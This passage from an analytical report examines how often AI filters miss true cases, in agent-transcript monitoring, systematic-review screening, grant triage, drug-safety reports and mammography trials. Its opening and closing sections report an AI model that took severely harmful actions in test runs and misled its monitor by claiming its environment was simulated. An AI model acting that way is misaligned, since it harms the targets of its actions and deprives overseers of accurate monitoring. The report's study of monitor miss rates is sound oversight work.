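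Larger tests than this one use invented cases. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), a summary of METR's pilot assessment of agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gives a catch rate of more than 80% for monitors in artificial scenarios. A miss rate of up to 20% would be respectable, and much lower than the language models' miss rate on the kernel warnings. But if a monitor read only 25% of transcripts and caught 80% of the cases in them, it would find only 20% of all cases. If it read 0.2%, it would find one in 625.

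Artificial scenarios are also limited to what their designers thought of. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not shown that its models might behave this badly. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real and had no solution within the permitted targets. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. A monitor tested only on the earlier scenarios could have had an excellent catch rate without reading a single transcript in which an agent argued that its victims did not exist.

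## AI screening of research papers, grant proposals and drug safety reports

An AI company has no complete list of the transcripts its monitors should have flagged, but researchers who test AI filters on systematic reviews have a much more complete list of the studies a filter should keep. A systematic review tries to find every study on a question, such as whether a drug shortens an illness, and to combine the results. Published reviews list their search terms and the studies they included, so anyone can repeat the search, have a model screen the results and count how many of the included studies it discards.

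### What human screeners miss

Reviewers search broadly to avoid overlooking anything, and most of what they find is irrelevant. They first read only titles and abstracts, then read the full text of the papers that remain. *TiAb Review Plugin* cites field data in which the median review had 2,928 records to screen. About 8% of records reached the full-text stage, and about 1% ended up in the review. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) cites an average of 89 seconds per paper, so 2,928 records would take one person about 72 hours. Most organisations in the field nevertheless recommend that two people screen everything independently, according to *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*.

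Adding a second screener greatly reduces the number of relevant studies missed. Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues (2020), in *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, recruited 280 volunteers through Cochrane Crowd, an online platform where people help with medical reviews. They randomly assigned each volunteer 100 abstracts on one of two topics. The volunteers made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts from two published reviews, so about 12 people judged each abstract. A single screener missed 13.4% of the relevant studies (95% interval 9–19%), while a pair missed 2.5% (1–5%). Pairs also passed 31% of the irrelevant abstracts, compared with 21% for single screeners.

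If two screeners' mistakes were unrelated, a pair would miss 1.8% of studies (13.4% of 13.4%). The measured rate of 2.5% is not much higher, so the volunteers mostly overlooked different studies.

The 13% figure comes from volunteers who had completed a training exercise, and it doesn't apply to every screener. *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* collected four evaluations covering 23 single screenings, and excluded evaluations that used students or people without screening experience. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* reports that the median share of studies missed was 5%, with a range of 0% to 58%.

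### Language models as screeners

Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025), in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, repeated the searches for all 23 reviews in one issue of the Cochrane Library, a leading collection of medical reviews. They had five language models screen the resulting 119,695 abstracts, of which 271 belonged to studies included in the original reviews. The table gives their results, with the last column calculated from their figures.

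| Model | Relevant studies missed | Irrelevant abstracts discarded | Share of discards that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 42% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 95% | 99.98% |
| Llama 3 70B | 16% | 78% | 99.95% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18% | 98% | 99.96% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24% | 98% | 99.94% |

Gemini wrongly discarded almost a quarter of the relevant studies, even though 99.94% of the studies it discarded were irrelevant. Only 0.2% of all the studies were relevant, so discarding every study would have been correct 99.8% of the time.

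GPT-3.5, the oldest model, missed the fewest relevant studies because its prompt pushed it heavily towards inclusion. It missed none of 271, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 1.4%, but people would still have to read 58% of the irrelevant abstracts. Sanghera and colleagues chose the other models' prompts for their balanced accuracy, which gives misses no extra weight when relevant studies are rare. GPT-4o's rates imply a d′ of about 2.9. If its scores for relevant and irrelevant abstracts were equally spread, it could have missed only 1% of the relevant studies while passing about 27% of the irrelevant abstracts, so a lower cut-off would probably have made it a better filter than GPT-3.5.

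Combining two models helped less than combining two people. When an abstract was kept if either GPT-4o or Claude chose to keep it, the pair missed 17 of the 271 studies. GPT-4o alone missed 26 and Claude alone missed 48, so if their mistakes had been unrelated, the pair would have missed about five. The models tended to miss the same studies, so adding a second model helps less than its own miss rate suggests.

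In a sample of 800 abstracts from the same material, with a much higher share of relevant ones, three human researchers each missed between 22% and 28% of the relevant studies, while GPT-4o missed 9%. The original authors' miss rate was zero only because their own decisions were the reference verdict.

More recent systems have lower reported miss rates. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes otto-SR, which screened 32,357 records from five reviews. It missed 3.3% of the relevant studies and discarded 97.9% of the irrelevant records. Graduate-level human researchers missed 18.3% of the relevant studies while discarding about the same share of irrelevant records, so otto-SR must have been better at telling relevant from irrelevant, not just more willing to include records.

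In *TiAb Review Plugin*, Gemini 3.0 Flash missed 0% to 6% of the relevant papers on five public datasets and reduced the number of records people had to screen by 49% to 88%. These datasets are small for measuring rare errors. One with 1,038 records, 2% of them relevant, would contain about 20 relevant papers, and finding all 20 would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 16%. On the dataset used for tuning, Gemini found 96.1% of the relevant papers, and none of nine other models found more. The newest of those models tended to miss more relevant papers but passed fewer irrelevant ones.

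Huotala and colleagues also found little improvement between generations of models. On software engineering reviews, the average Matthews correlation coefficient was 0.347 for seven older models and 0.365 for eight newer ones. The coefficient is 0 for verdicts no better than chance and 1 for perfect ones. It combines false positives and false negatives, so it doesn't show whether the newer models wrongly excluded fewer papers. But the small gain suggests that an organisation shouldn't count on the next model to fix a filter that misses too much.

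### Studies at the bottom of the ranking

A filter can easily find most relevant studies and still score a few of them very low. In *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026) asked GPT-5 to rank 144,120 abstracts from 25 Cochrane reviews by how likely each was to be included. The prompt gave the review's criteria and an example of an included study. Of the 535 papers that reported a study's main results, 425 (79%) ranked in the top 15%. A team that read only the top 15% would have missed the other 110.

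Reviewers working down the ranked list would have had to read 89% of all abstracts to reach the last of the 535 papers, and 96% to reach the last of the supplementary papers, such as study protocols and interim findings. Sung and colleagues could not explain the low rankings, and conclude that people still need to review every abstract when the aim is to find all eligible studies.

That result is much worse than otto-SR's, even though the model is strong. Part of the difference may come from the task, because ranking thousands of abstracts could be harder than checking each one against written criteria. Sung and colleagues also tested ASReviewLab, a specialised tool that learns from the user's decisions during screening. On ten reviews, it had still not found 11% of the included papers after 500 abstracts.

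### Why one review's miss rate doesn't carry over to another

Average sensitivity hides large differences between reviews. Huotala and colleagues found bigger differences between reviews than between models, and they cite an experiment in which GPT-4o found 55%, 50%, 100% and 72% of the relevant papers for four software engineering reviews. In *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026), an open model, gpt-oss-120b, screened studies of seven dangerous pathogens with the same set-up for each and missed 23% of the relevant papers on Zika and 36% of those on Marburg virus. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* reports better and steadier results on five other reviews. Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash missed at most 10% of eligible studies in any of the five, although a third model, Qwen 2.5, missed between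 11% and 23%.

Some of this variation is chance. In 12 of the 23 reviews that Sanghera and colleagues used, the repeated search found nine or fewer included studies, so missing just one would give a miss rate of at least 11%. Differences between the reviews also explain some of the variation. Human and AI screeners tended to struggle with the same reviews, though the relationship was weak, and Sanghera and colleagues suggest unclear inclusion criteria may be one reason.

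The measured false negative rate also depends on the choice of reference verdict. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* tested GPT-4o on a review of treatments for anhedonia, a loss of pleasure or interest. The model found 100% of the studies included in the final review, but between 58% and 100% of the records that people had passed at the title and abstract stage. Reviewers rejected most of those extra records after reading the full papers, so a filter that discards them saves work without harming the review. The final list is therefore the better reference for this kind of filter.

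Even the final list can be incomplete, because people may have discarded a relevant paper before anyone read it in full. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, the screening workflows that decided which papers to retrieve had left out 209 records. A later run of GPT-5.4 kept 13 of them. On a second look, 11 of these were clearly irrelevant, but the other two should have been read in full. Because such papers aren't on the final list, a model's score doesn't improve if it keeps them or drop if it discards them.

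Some published sensitivities may also be too high. *Large language models for systematic reviews* examined 229 studies that tested language models on this kind of work and found that almost none described safeguards to keep the test data from influencing the set-up. If researchers adjust a prompt until it finds every paper in one review, that result is a poor guide to how the prompt will perform on the next. The models' training data may also have included well-known published reviews and their lists of studies.

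### When a lost study changes the conclusion

Many reviews combine their studies in a meta-analysis, a weighted average in which more precise studies count for more. Suppose ten equally large trials estimate by how many days a drug shortens an illness. The estimates average 2 days, and each has a standard error of 3 days. The standard error of the average is 3/√10, or 0.95 days, which gives a 95% interval of 0.1 to 3.9 days. The interval excludes zero, so the reviewers would report that the drug works.

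If the filter discards a trial that estimated a benefit of 2 days, the average stays at 2 and the interval barely excludes zero. If the discarded trial's estimate was 5 days, the average of the other nine falls to 1.7 days and the interval becomes −0.3 to 3.6, so the review would no longer find a statistically significant benefit. If the average had been 6 days instead of 2, losing any ordinary trial would not have changed the conclusion. A missed study matters most when there is little evidence, when the result is close to the threshold for significance, or when the study is much larger than the others.

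The few studies that have tested whether missed studies change a review's conclusions have had conflicting results. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection* cites two studies of screening by one person. In one, the missed studies changed no conclusions, while in the other, single screening substantially changed them in three of six screenings. The developers of otto-SR tested the effect of adding studies instead. They used it to redo and update the main analyses of 12 Cochrane reviews, with two people checking every discrepancy. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, though some of the additional ones may have appeared after the original searches. In the new analyses, the results of two reviews became statistically significant and those of a third lost significance. otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review.

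The realistic comparison for AI screening is with human-made reviews, which are also incomplete. *Reliability of meta-analyses in ecology and evolution* found that meta-analyses on one topic had missed, on average, at least 10% of the studies they should have included. Unlike bug bounty staff, reviewers have a second chance to find a missed paper, because they may see it cited in another paper.

Cochrane, the organisation behind the Cochrane Library, is testing two commercial screening tools while teams update real reviews, and it planned to have results in late 2026. Under the rules in Gartlehner's *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, the trial stops using a tool for screening if its measured sensitivity falls below 80%, or if the upper end of the 95% interval falls below 95%. GPT-4o's result on the 23 reviews would fail the second rule. The single volunteers in the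 2020 experiment, whose interval ended at 91%, would also fail it, but the pairs of volunteers would pass.

The second rule is much easier to satisfy with little data. A tool that found 18 of 20 relevant studies would stay in the trial because its interval extends above 95%, while one that found 180 of 200 would be removed, although both missed 10%. Passing therefore means that a tool might be good enough. That is a reasonable standard for continuing an experiment, but a weak one for letting the tool discard papers on its own.

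### Grant proposals at the "la Caixa" Foundation

Research funders have a similar shortage of readers. The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona uses AI to screen biomedical proposals before full peer review. *AI-assisted pre-screening of biomedical research proposals* (2024), the foundation's account of its pilot, describes an algorithm that identifies immature proposals and suggests their removal to a human overseer.

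*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) describes a foundation that has two experts quickly review each of the proposals its model scores lowest. The foundation rejects a proposal at this stage only if both experts also judge it weak. If either expert disagrees, the proposal goes on to three detailed reviews like any other.

*When AI rejects your grant proposal* describes one foundation's funding round, in which three AI algorithms screened 714 applications and flagged 122 as having a low chance of success. Two human reviewers overrode the flag on 46 of the 122 (38%), and the foundation rejected the other 76. It sent the remaining 638 proposals to specialists and funded 34.

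The 38% rescue rate is weak evidence of a high AI error rate, because one expert's objection was enough to save a proposal. If the two experts judged independently, they would have produced that rate by each objecting to about 21% of the flagged proposals. A rescued proposal also wasn't necessarily a good one, since about 95% of the proposals that reached the specialists failed anyway.

These counts do not include a miss rate. If a true report is a proposal that deserves funding, the miss rate depends largely on how many of the 34 winners were among the 46 rescued proposals. If rescued proposals won funding as often as the rest, two or three of them would have won, and the AI acting alone would have lost about 7% of the winners. Rejecting 122 proposals at random would have lost about 17%. The true figure for the AI could be zero, or considerably more than 7%. The 76 rejected proposals add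 a separate uncertainty because none received the detailed reviews that might have shown a mistake.

Accuracy would be a misleading measure, since rejecting all 714 applications would have been 95% accurate. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (2026) argues that accuracy and precision also hide the unequal consequences of the two errors. A weak proposal that gets through takes up an afternoon or so of some reviewers' time, while a researcher whose proposal is wrongly rejected may lose the project.

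Funding decisions are also an unreliable reference for counting false negatives. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 4,000 social science proposals in which reviewers' scores had a correlation of only 0.2. A different panel would probably have chosen some different winners, as the second committees at NeurIPS did. Even a complete count of the winning proposals that an AI screened out would therefore partly reflect luck.

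### Reports of suspected drug side effects

Once a drug is on the market, regulators collect reports of suspected side effects from patients, doctors and manufacturers. *Trust but Verify* describes how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles them. Staff define what counts as a case of, say, liver failure and gather the matching reports. Experts then read these together, noting details such as when the symptoms began, what other drugs the patient was taking and what other illnesses they had. They compare the cases with the drug's label and what is known about how the drug works.

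Drug safety monitoring also uses disproportionality scores, which compare how often a side effect appears in reports about one drug and in reports about others. If 2% of a drug's reports mention liver failure, compared with 0.5% for all other drugs, the share is four times as high for that drug. A high score is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the drug is responsible, because many side effects go unreported and nobody knows exactly how many people took the drug.

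When an AI filter chooses which drug safety reports experts read, the others can stay in the database and still count in the statistics, so a miss is usually less serious than a wrongly closed bug report. Several reports may also describe the same danger. If a rare reaction has three reports, a filter that misses 30% of true reports at random has only a 2.7% chance of missing all of them. But reports of an unfamiliar reaction probably resemble one another, so a filter that misses the first may well miss the rest.

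Without a filter, experts often leave most reports unread. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2022) write in *Automatic assessment of adverse drug reaction reports with interactive visual exploration* that experts at China's monitoring centres reviewed only a few of the many reports received each year. In that situation, even a mediocre ranking could help experts find more true reports.

Some of the rankings tested so far are mediocre. *Drug-specific safety signal prioritization of antibody-drug conjugates in breast cancer* describes models that prioritise FDA reports about a group of cancer drugs by looking for 11 kinds of important side effect. The developers trained the models on 5,288 reports filed by the end of 2022 and tested them on 8,241 later ones. The AUC ranged from 0.59 for allergic and infusion reactions to 0.77 for lung inflammation. If the scores of true reports and other reports were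 equally spread, a filter with an AUC of 0.77 would have to pass about 72% of the other reports to miss only 5% of the true ones.

The models concentrated true reports near the top of the ranking. Eye damage was 3.4 times as common in the top tenth as overall. Experts who read only that tenth would miss about 66% of the eye damage reports, compared with 90% if they read a random tenth. The ranking is therefore useful for deciding what to read first, but using it to ignore the rest would be dangerous.

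Other models look for links between a drug and a side effect across many reports, so their sensitivity is the share of links they find, not the share of reports. *Detecting early safety signals of infliximab using machine learning algorithms* tested such models on an immune-suppressing drug. On Korean data, the two machine learning methods flagged four of five side effects that were later added to the drug's label, in the first year that each appeared in the reports. The standard statistics flagged none of them that early. On FDA data, the better method missed 36% of the links (a sensitivity of 64%). The share of individual reports that a filter would wrongly discard can't be worked out from this figure, because a method can find a link from some of the reports and overlook the others.

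Measuring that share would also require agreement about which reports are true. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* notes that one of the most widely used systems for judging whether a drug caused a reaction relies heavily on expert interpretation, and experts' verdicts vary.

Under international guidance, the amount of human checking depends on the risk. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which brings together regulators, companies and researchers, published *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* in 2025. The CIOMS working group distinguished two arrangements, quoted in RAPS's *International group proposes best practices for AI*. With a "human in the loop", a person and the machine reach the decision together, while with a "human on the loop", the machine decides or returns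 a result and a person checks it.

For a filter, the second arrangement can reveal misses only if the person also checks some of the reports that the model set aside.

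## Double reading and AI triage in breast screening

Most organisations have to reread discarded reports to learn what their filter missed. Breast screening programmes can learn of many misses without rereading mammograms, because an overlooked tumour often keeps growing until a doctor diagnoses it. Researchers have also run large trials that use AI to decide how much human attention each mammogram gets.

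### What the second reader adds

Many European programmes use double reading, in which two trained readers examine every mammogram, usually independently. If they disagree about whether to recall the woman for further tests, a third reader or a small group arbitrates. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* describes 46 English centres, where every reader had to examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year. Thirteen centres sent disagreements to a third reader and 33 sent them to a group. To limit recalls, some also arbitrated cases in which both readers wanted a recall.

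The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) include a meta-analysis comparing double reading with single reading. The table gives its estimates per 100,000 mammograms.

| | Single reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 460 | 497 |
| Cancers diagnosed before the next screen | 220 | 172 |
| Women recalled | 6,030 | 6,512 |

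A single reader missed 25% of cancers and two readers missed 17% (sensitivities of 75% and 83%). These figures come from three studies that all used film, which digital mammography has since largely replaced, and their uncertainty ranges overlap widely. With a second reader, each additional cancer found came with about 13 additional recalls, though the rise in recalls could be due to chance.

Whether double reading raises or lowers recalls depends largely on arbitration. A second reader may only be able to add names to the recall list, but an arbitrator can remove them. In *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography*, another meta-analysis, double reading with arbitration raised the odds of finding a cancer by 2% to 15% and lowered the odds of a recall by 4% to 8%. The computer aids of that period did worse than a second human reader, increasing recalls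 without clearly increasing the number of cancers found.

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) shows the same pattern in a year of data on 805,206 women from 33 English centres. The first reader wanted to recall 38,295 (4.76%). The second reader added 11,562, and arbitration then removed 16,994, which left 32,863 (4.08%). The centres found 7,055 cancers, including 627 (8.9%) that only the second reader had spotted. These tended to be smaller and less aggressive than the rest. They were also more often confined to the milk ducts, and some cancers of that kind never become dangerous.

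The 7,055 cancers exclude any that arbitrators mistakenly discarded. If just 1% of the 16,994 women they removed had cancer, they missed about 170 cancers, more than a quarter of the number the second reader added.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a Dutch study of 99,013 digital mammograms, found a slightly larger benefit. Recalls by the first reader detected 616 cancers, and recalls by the second reader detected another 82, about 12% of the total. The second reader recalled 612 more women to find them, which raised the recall rate from 3.0% to 3.6%. An AI system that replaces the second reader therefore has to make up for losing roughly one in ten of the cancers that screening now finds.

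### Cancers that appear between screens

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screen. A programme with good cancer records can count these without rereading the mammograms it cleared. England invites women for screening every three years. According to its official guidance on interval cancers, *Breast screening* (2024), screening finds cancer in about 9 of every 1,000 women, and about 3 of every 1,000 have an interval cancer.

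Many interval cancers were not yet visible at the time of the screen, so they are not misses. English centres therefore have at least two people independently review the earlier mammogram before they see the images from the diagnosis. About 80% of interval cancers were not visible on the earlier mammogram, 13% showed subtle signs that most readers would have overlooked, and 7% showed signs that most readers would have caught. The miss rate depends heavily on which of these groups are counted as misses.

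| Interval cancers counted as misses | Misses per 1,000 women | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 25% |
| Those with any visible sign | 0.6 | 6% |
| Those that most readers would have caught | 0.2 | 2% |

Trials usually count all of them. This makes sense for comparing two groups of similar women, because both groups should have about the same number of tumours that are invisible on a mammogram. Counting them all also means that even a perfect reader would have a sensitivity well below 100%.

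Reviewers elsewhere classify more interval cancers as misses. Houssami and Hunter (2017), in *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*, put the usual share at 20% to 25%. In Switzerland, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, reported that radiologists considered 37 of 119 (31%) potentially missed. English readers are not necessarily better, because their guidance counts a case as a clear miss only if every reviewer would have recalled the woman. Cases with signs that are obvious only with hindsight go into a milder category. Houssami and Hunter cite a pilot study in which reviewers who knew they were looking at interval cancers saw suspicious signs more often than reviewers who came across the same mammograms in their ordinary work.

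Where women are screened every two years, most interval cancers appear in the second year. Houssami and Hunter describe a Dutch review of 800 interval cancers in which 31% of those from the first year were misses, compared with 19% of those from the second. A programme that stopped counting after a year would get results sooner, and a larger share of the cancers it counted would be real misses, but it would overlook many other misses.

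Counts of interval cancers also omit missed tumours that grow slowly enough to go undiagnosed until the next screen. In *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer*, radiologists re-examined the previous mammograms of 1,225 women whose cancer had been found at screening. They classified 22% of the cancers as missed at the previous screen and another 32% as having shown minimal signs. They knew that every woman had cancer, so the 22% may be too high. But if it held in England, about 2 women in every 1,000 would have a cancer that readers had missed at the previous screen. That is about three times the number of missed interval cancers, even if 20% to 25% of interval cancers are misses. The missed cancers found a round late probably do less harm on average, since the tumours that had been invisible at the previous screen were more often high grade.

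### The MASAI trial

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used interval cancers as its main measure. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the software marked suspicious areas on examinations scoring 8 or more.

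| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from the systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which also reports that radiologists in the AI group did 44.2% fewer readings.

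The trial was designed to show that AI support would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, and it narrowly succeeded. Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, describes the result as a 12% reduction. That is the best estimate, but the 95% interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so AI support may not have reduced interval cancers.

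The gain in sensitivity is better established, but fewer interval cancers explain only part of it. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, so for the AI group it is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55). It rises when interval cancers become rarer, and also when screening finds more tumours that would not have caused symptoms before the next round. Even if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would have risen to about 78%. Per 1,000 women, the AI group had 1.4 more cancers found at screening but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would probably have gone undetected for the two years. The next screen would have found some of them, and others might never have caused symptoms. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto that the team plans to study the next round. If AI support mostly brought diagnoses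 forward, screening should then find fewer cancers in the AI group.

At least one radiologist read every examination in MASAI, so a cancer that the software scored at 1 could still be found. Using one reader instead of two halves the reading work on an examination, so a 44% saving means that about 88% of examinations had a single reader. MASAI is strong evidence that AI can decide which examinations need a second reader, at least when it also assists the first reader. It did not test what happens when AI clears an examination and no radiologist reads it.

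The trial also can't separate the effects of the two things the software did. Removing the second reader from most examinations may well have caused some cancers to be missed, while the scores and marks helped radiologists find others. An organisation that used AI only to reduce human review, without helping the remaining reviewers, could get a worse result.

Murphy's *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%* describes a French study in which researchers applied AI to 55,589 past mammograms and found that about 77% of them could have gone without a second reading. Of 12 additional cancers in the study, one was in the group the AI had classified as low-risk. That is 8%, but with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 35%.

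ScreenTrustCAD, another trial covered by *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, came closer to testing AI on its own. It compared different combinations of readers on the same examinations. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer, with a 95% interval from 7% fewer to 4% more. Even if the totals were equal, AI alone could miss many cancers that radiologists would have caught and make up the number by finding others.

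### Gross and net misses

A gross miss is any cancer in an examination that the AI rules out. A net miss is a gross miss that a radiologist would have caught. The difference matters because radiologists miss cancers too, and a filter does no additional harm by ruling out a cancer that the radiologist would also have missed. A 2020 simulation described in *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* suggested that AI could clear many women without losing any cancer that radiologists would have found. That would mean zero net misses, but there could still have been gross misses.

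Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, studied 114,229 mammograms that radiologists at one Californian institution had read between 2006 and 2023. Within a year of the mammogram, 864 of the women were diagnosed with breast cancer. The radiologists had recalled 716 of them and missed the other 148. Mirai, an open-source model, then scored every mammogram for the risk of cancer within a year, and Bernstein and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms at or below a given score.

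They focused on two cut-offs. A score of 0.20 gives the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, a standard statistical choice. They estimated that ruling out examinations with a cut-off of 0.05 would not increase missed cancers overall, under an assumption about the radiologists explained below. The table adds two more cut-offs from their data.

| Cut-off | Examinations ruled out | Gross misses | Net misses | Radiologists' finds lost | Cancers radiologists missed in the examinations still read |
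|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10% | 3 | 2 | 0.3% | 147 |
| 0.05 | 36% | 49 | 30 | 4% | 129 |
| 0.10 | 56% | 123 | 75 | 10% | 100 |
| 0.20 | 75% | 223 | 141 | 20% | 66 |

At 0.20, the filter would have discarded 26% of all cancers and 20% of those that radiologists had found. Yet only 0.26% of the discarded examinations were gross misses and 0.17% were net misses.

The losses also grow faster than the savings. Up to a cut-off of 0.05, the filter loses one net cancer for about every 1,400 examinations it spares the radiologists. Between 0.05 and 0.20, it loses one for about every 400.

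Besides saving time, ruling out examinations can prevent unnecessary recalls. Radiologists had recalled 9,176 women who turned out not to have cancer. The filter would have spared 2,444 of them the recall at the lower cut-off and 5,803 at the higher one.

Bernstein and colleagues' third measure allows for changes in how radiologists read. With fewer examinations to read, and a higher proportion containing cancer, they might find some cancers they would otherwise have missed. At the 0.05 cut-off, the examinations they still read contain 129 such cancers. Finding 23% of these would offset the 30 net misses, and finding 30%, or about 39, would more than offset them. At 0.20, only 66 such cancers remain, so finding all of them would not make up for the 141 lost.

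Bernstein and colleagues stress that the 30% is illustrative, and nobody knows the real figure. Radiologists who expect more cancers may also recall more healthy women. The extra cancers found through closer reading can offset those the filter discarded only in the totals, because they are found in different women.

AI can do better than Mirai. Mirai's results imply a separation (d′) of only about 1.3, and it could use only two-dimensional images, while the radiologists sometimes had three-dimensional ones as well. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested two versions of a commercial product, Transpara, on 117,709 examinations from Norway. Transpara scores examinations from 1 to 10. Leaving scores of 1 to 7 unread would have removed about 68% of the examinations from human review.

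| | Transpara 1.7 | Transpara 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening that would be lost (net misses) | 32 | 10 |
| Interval cancers among the unread examinations | 61 | 67 |
| Gross misses | 93 | 77 |
| Share of unread examinations without cancer | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The newer version would have lost about 1.4% of the cancers that radiologists found, compared with 4.3% for the older one. Net misses fell by more than two-thirds, while gross misses fell by only a sixth and the share of correct discards did not visibly change. Gross misses understate the improvement because most of them were interval cancers, which the radiologists had also cleared and which were often not yet visible.

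### AITIC, a prospective trial of ruling out examinations

All of these rule-out results come from old mammograms. AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested the approach during routine screening of 31,301 women between 2022 and 2024. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes the trial's AI strategy, in which examinations that Transpara 1.7 classified as low-risk counted as normal without a radiologist reading them. Two radiologists with AI support read the rest. This reduced the reading workload by 63.6%. The strategy found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 for standard double reading, and the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%.

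Every examination in the trial also went through standard double reading, so none went unread. This protected the women and let the researchers count net misses directly. ScreenPoint Medical, the company that makes Transpara, reports in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) that the AI strategy missed 11 cancers. In ten of the 11 cases, only one of the two standard readers had spotted the cancer, so most were probably subtle.

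Standard reading found about 197 cancers, so the AI strategy lost about 6% of them. The share lost by discarding may be lower, because radiologists may have read and cleared some of the 11 examinations. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports that the company expects 0.25 detectable cancers per 1,000 low-risk examinations. At that rate, the roughly 20,000 unread examinations would have contained about five detectable cancers.

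ScreenPoint Medical compares the 11 missed cancers with 54 missed without AI. That difference of 43 doesn't match the published detection rates, which imply that the AI strategy found about 31 more cancers than standard reading. The 54 may include cancers that were counted differently. Either way, the AI strategy clearly found more cancers than it lost.

But radiologists found the additional cancers in the examinations they read with AI support, so discarding the low-risk examinations should not get credit for them. A programme could keep that support and still have radiologists read the low-risk examinations. It might then find the same additional cancers and recover up to 11 more. This would take about 40,000 extra readings, or at least 3,600 for each cancer recovered, compared with about 320 per cancer for standard double reading in the trial. A programme that is short of radiologists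 might reasonably decide to use their time elsewhere, but it should base that decision on a comparison of AI support with and without the low-risk readings, not on the first comparison.

AITIC's results do not yet include gross misses, because cancers that both strategies missed will appear only as interval cancers or at later screens. The gains came only from ordinary digital mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image, neither detection nor recall changed significantly. ScreenPoint Medical notes that Transpara's approvals in the United States and Europe cover it only as an aid to a human reader, so they do not yet allow clinics to use it to clear examinations without one.

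### What carries over to other filters

Breast screening is an unusually favourable setting for a filter. The share of women with cancer changes slowly, so last year's false omission rate is a fair guide to this year's. The share of bug reports that are valid can change much faster, and a surge of worthless reports lowers the false omission rate even if the filter discards the same share of valid ones.

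Mammograms also vary far less than bug reports or transcripts, because they are standard views of the same part of the body. Tumours do not adapt to the software, whereas people who send bug reports can learn what gets past a filter. An AI agent can also mislead a monitor, as Mythos 5 did when it kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Even in mammography, the results differed between two versions of the same product and between two kinds of image. An organisation with more varied material should expect larger differences and measure its miss rate again whenever it changes the model or starts to receive a new kind of report.

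The largest difference between breast screening and monitoring AI agents is that missed tumours eventually become apparent. An agent that copied data it should not have touched may leave no later sign, so judging its monitor by outcomes would make the monitor seem more accurate than it is.

The idea of net misses carries over well to report filtering, but a filter will have fewer net misses the worse the human reviewers are. If tired analysts would have wrongly closed half of the true reports in the discard pile, net misses are only half of gross misses, but the organisation still loses all of those reports. It should count both gross and net misses, since it could also retrain the analysts.

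Other organisations can copy the designs of these trials too. For those that now have two people review each report, MASAI suggests a cautious first step of letting the filter remove one of the two reviewers. AITIC suggests running a filter for a while without acting on its discards, so that people still read everything and can immediately see which true reports the filter would have lost. But measuring the loss precisely takes many true reports. AITIC needed more than 31,000 women to obtain about 200 cancers, and its estimate of the share lost still ranges from about 3% to 10%. A security team that receives five true reports a month would need more than three years to collect as many.

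## How the filter and the human reviewer combine

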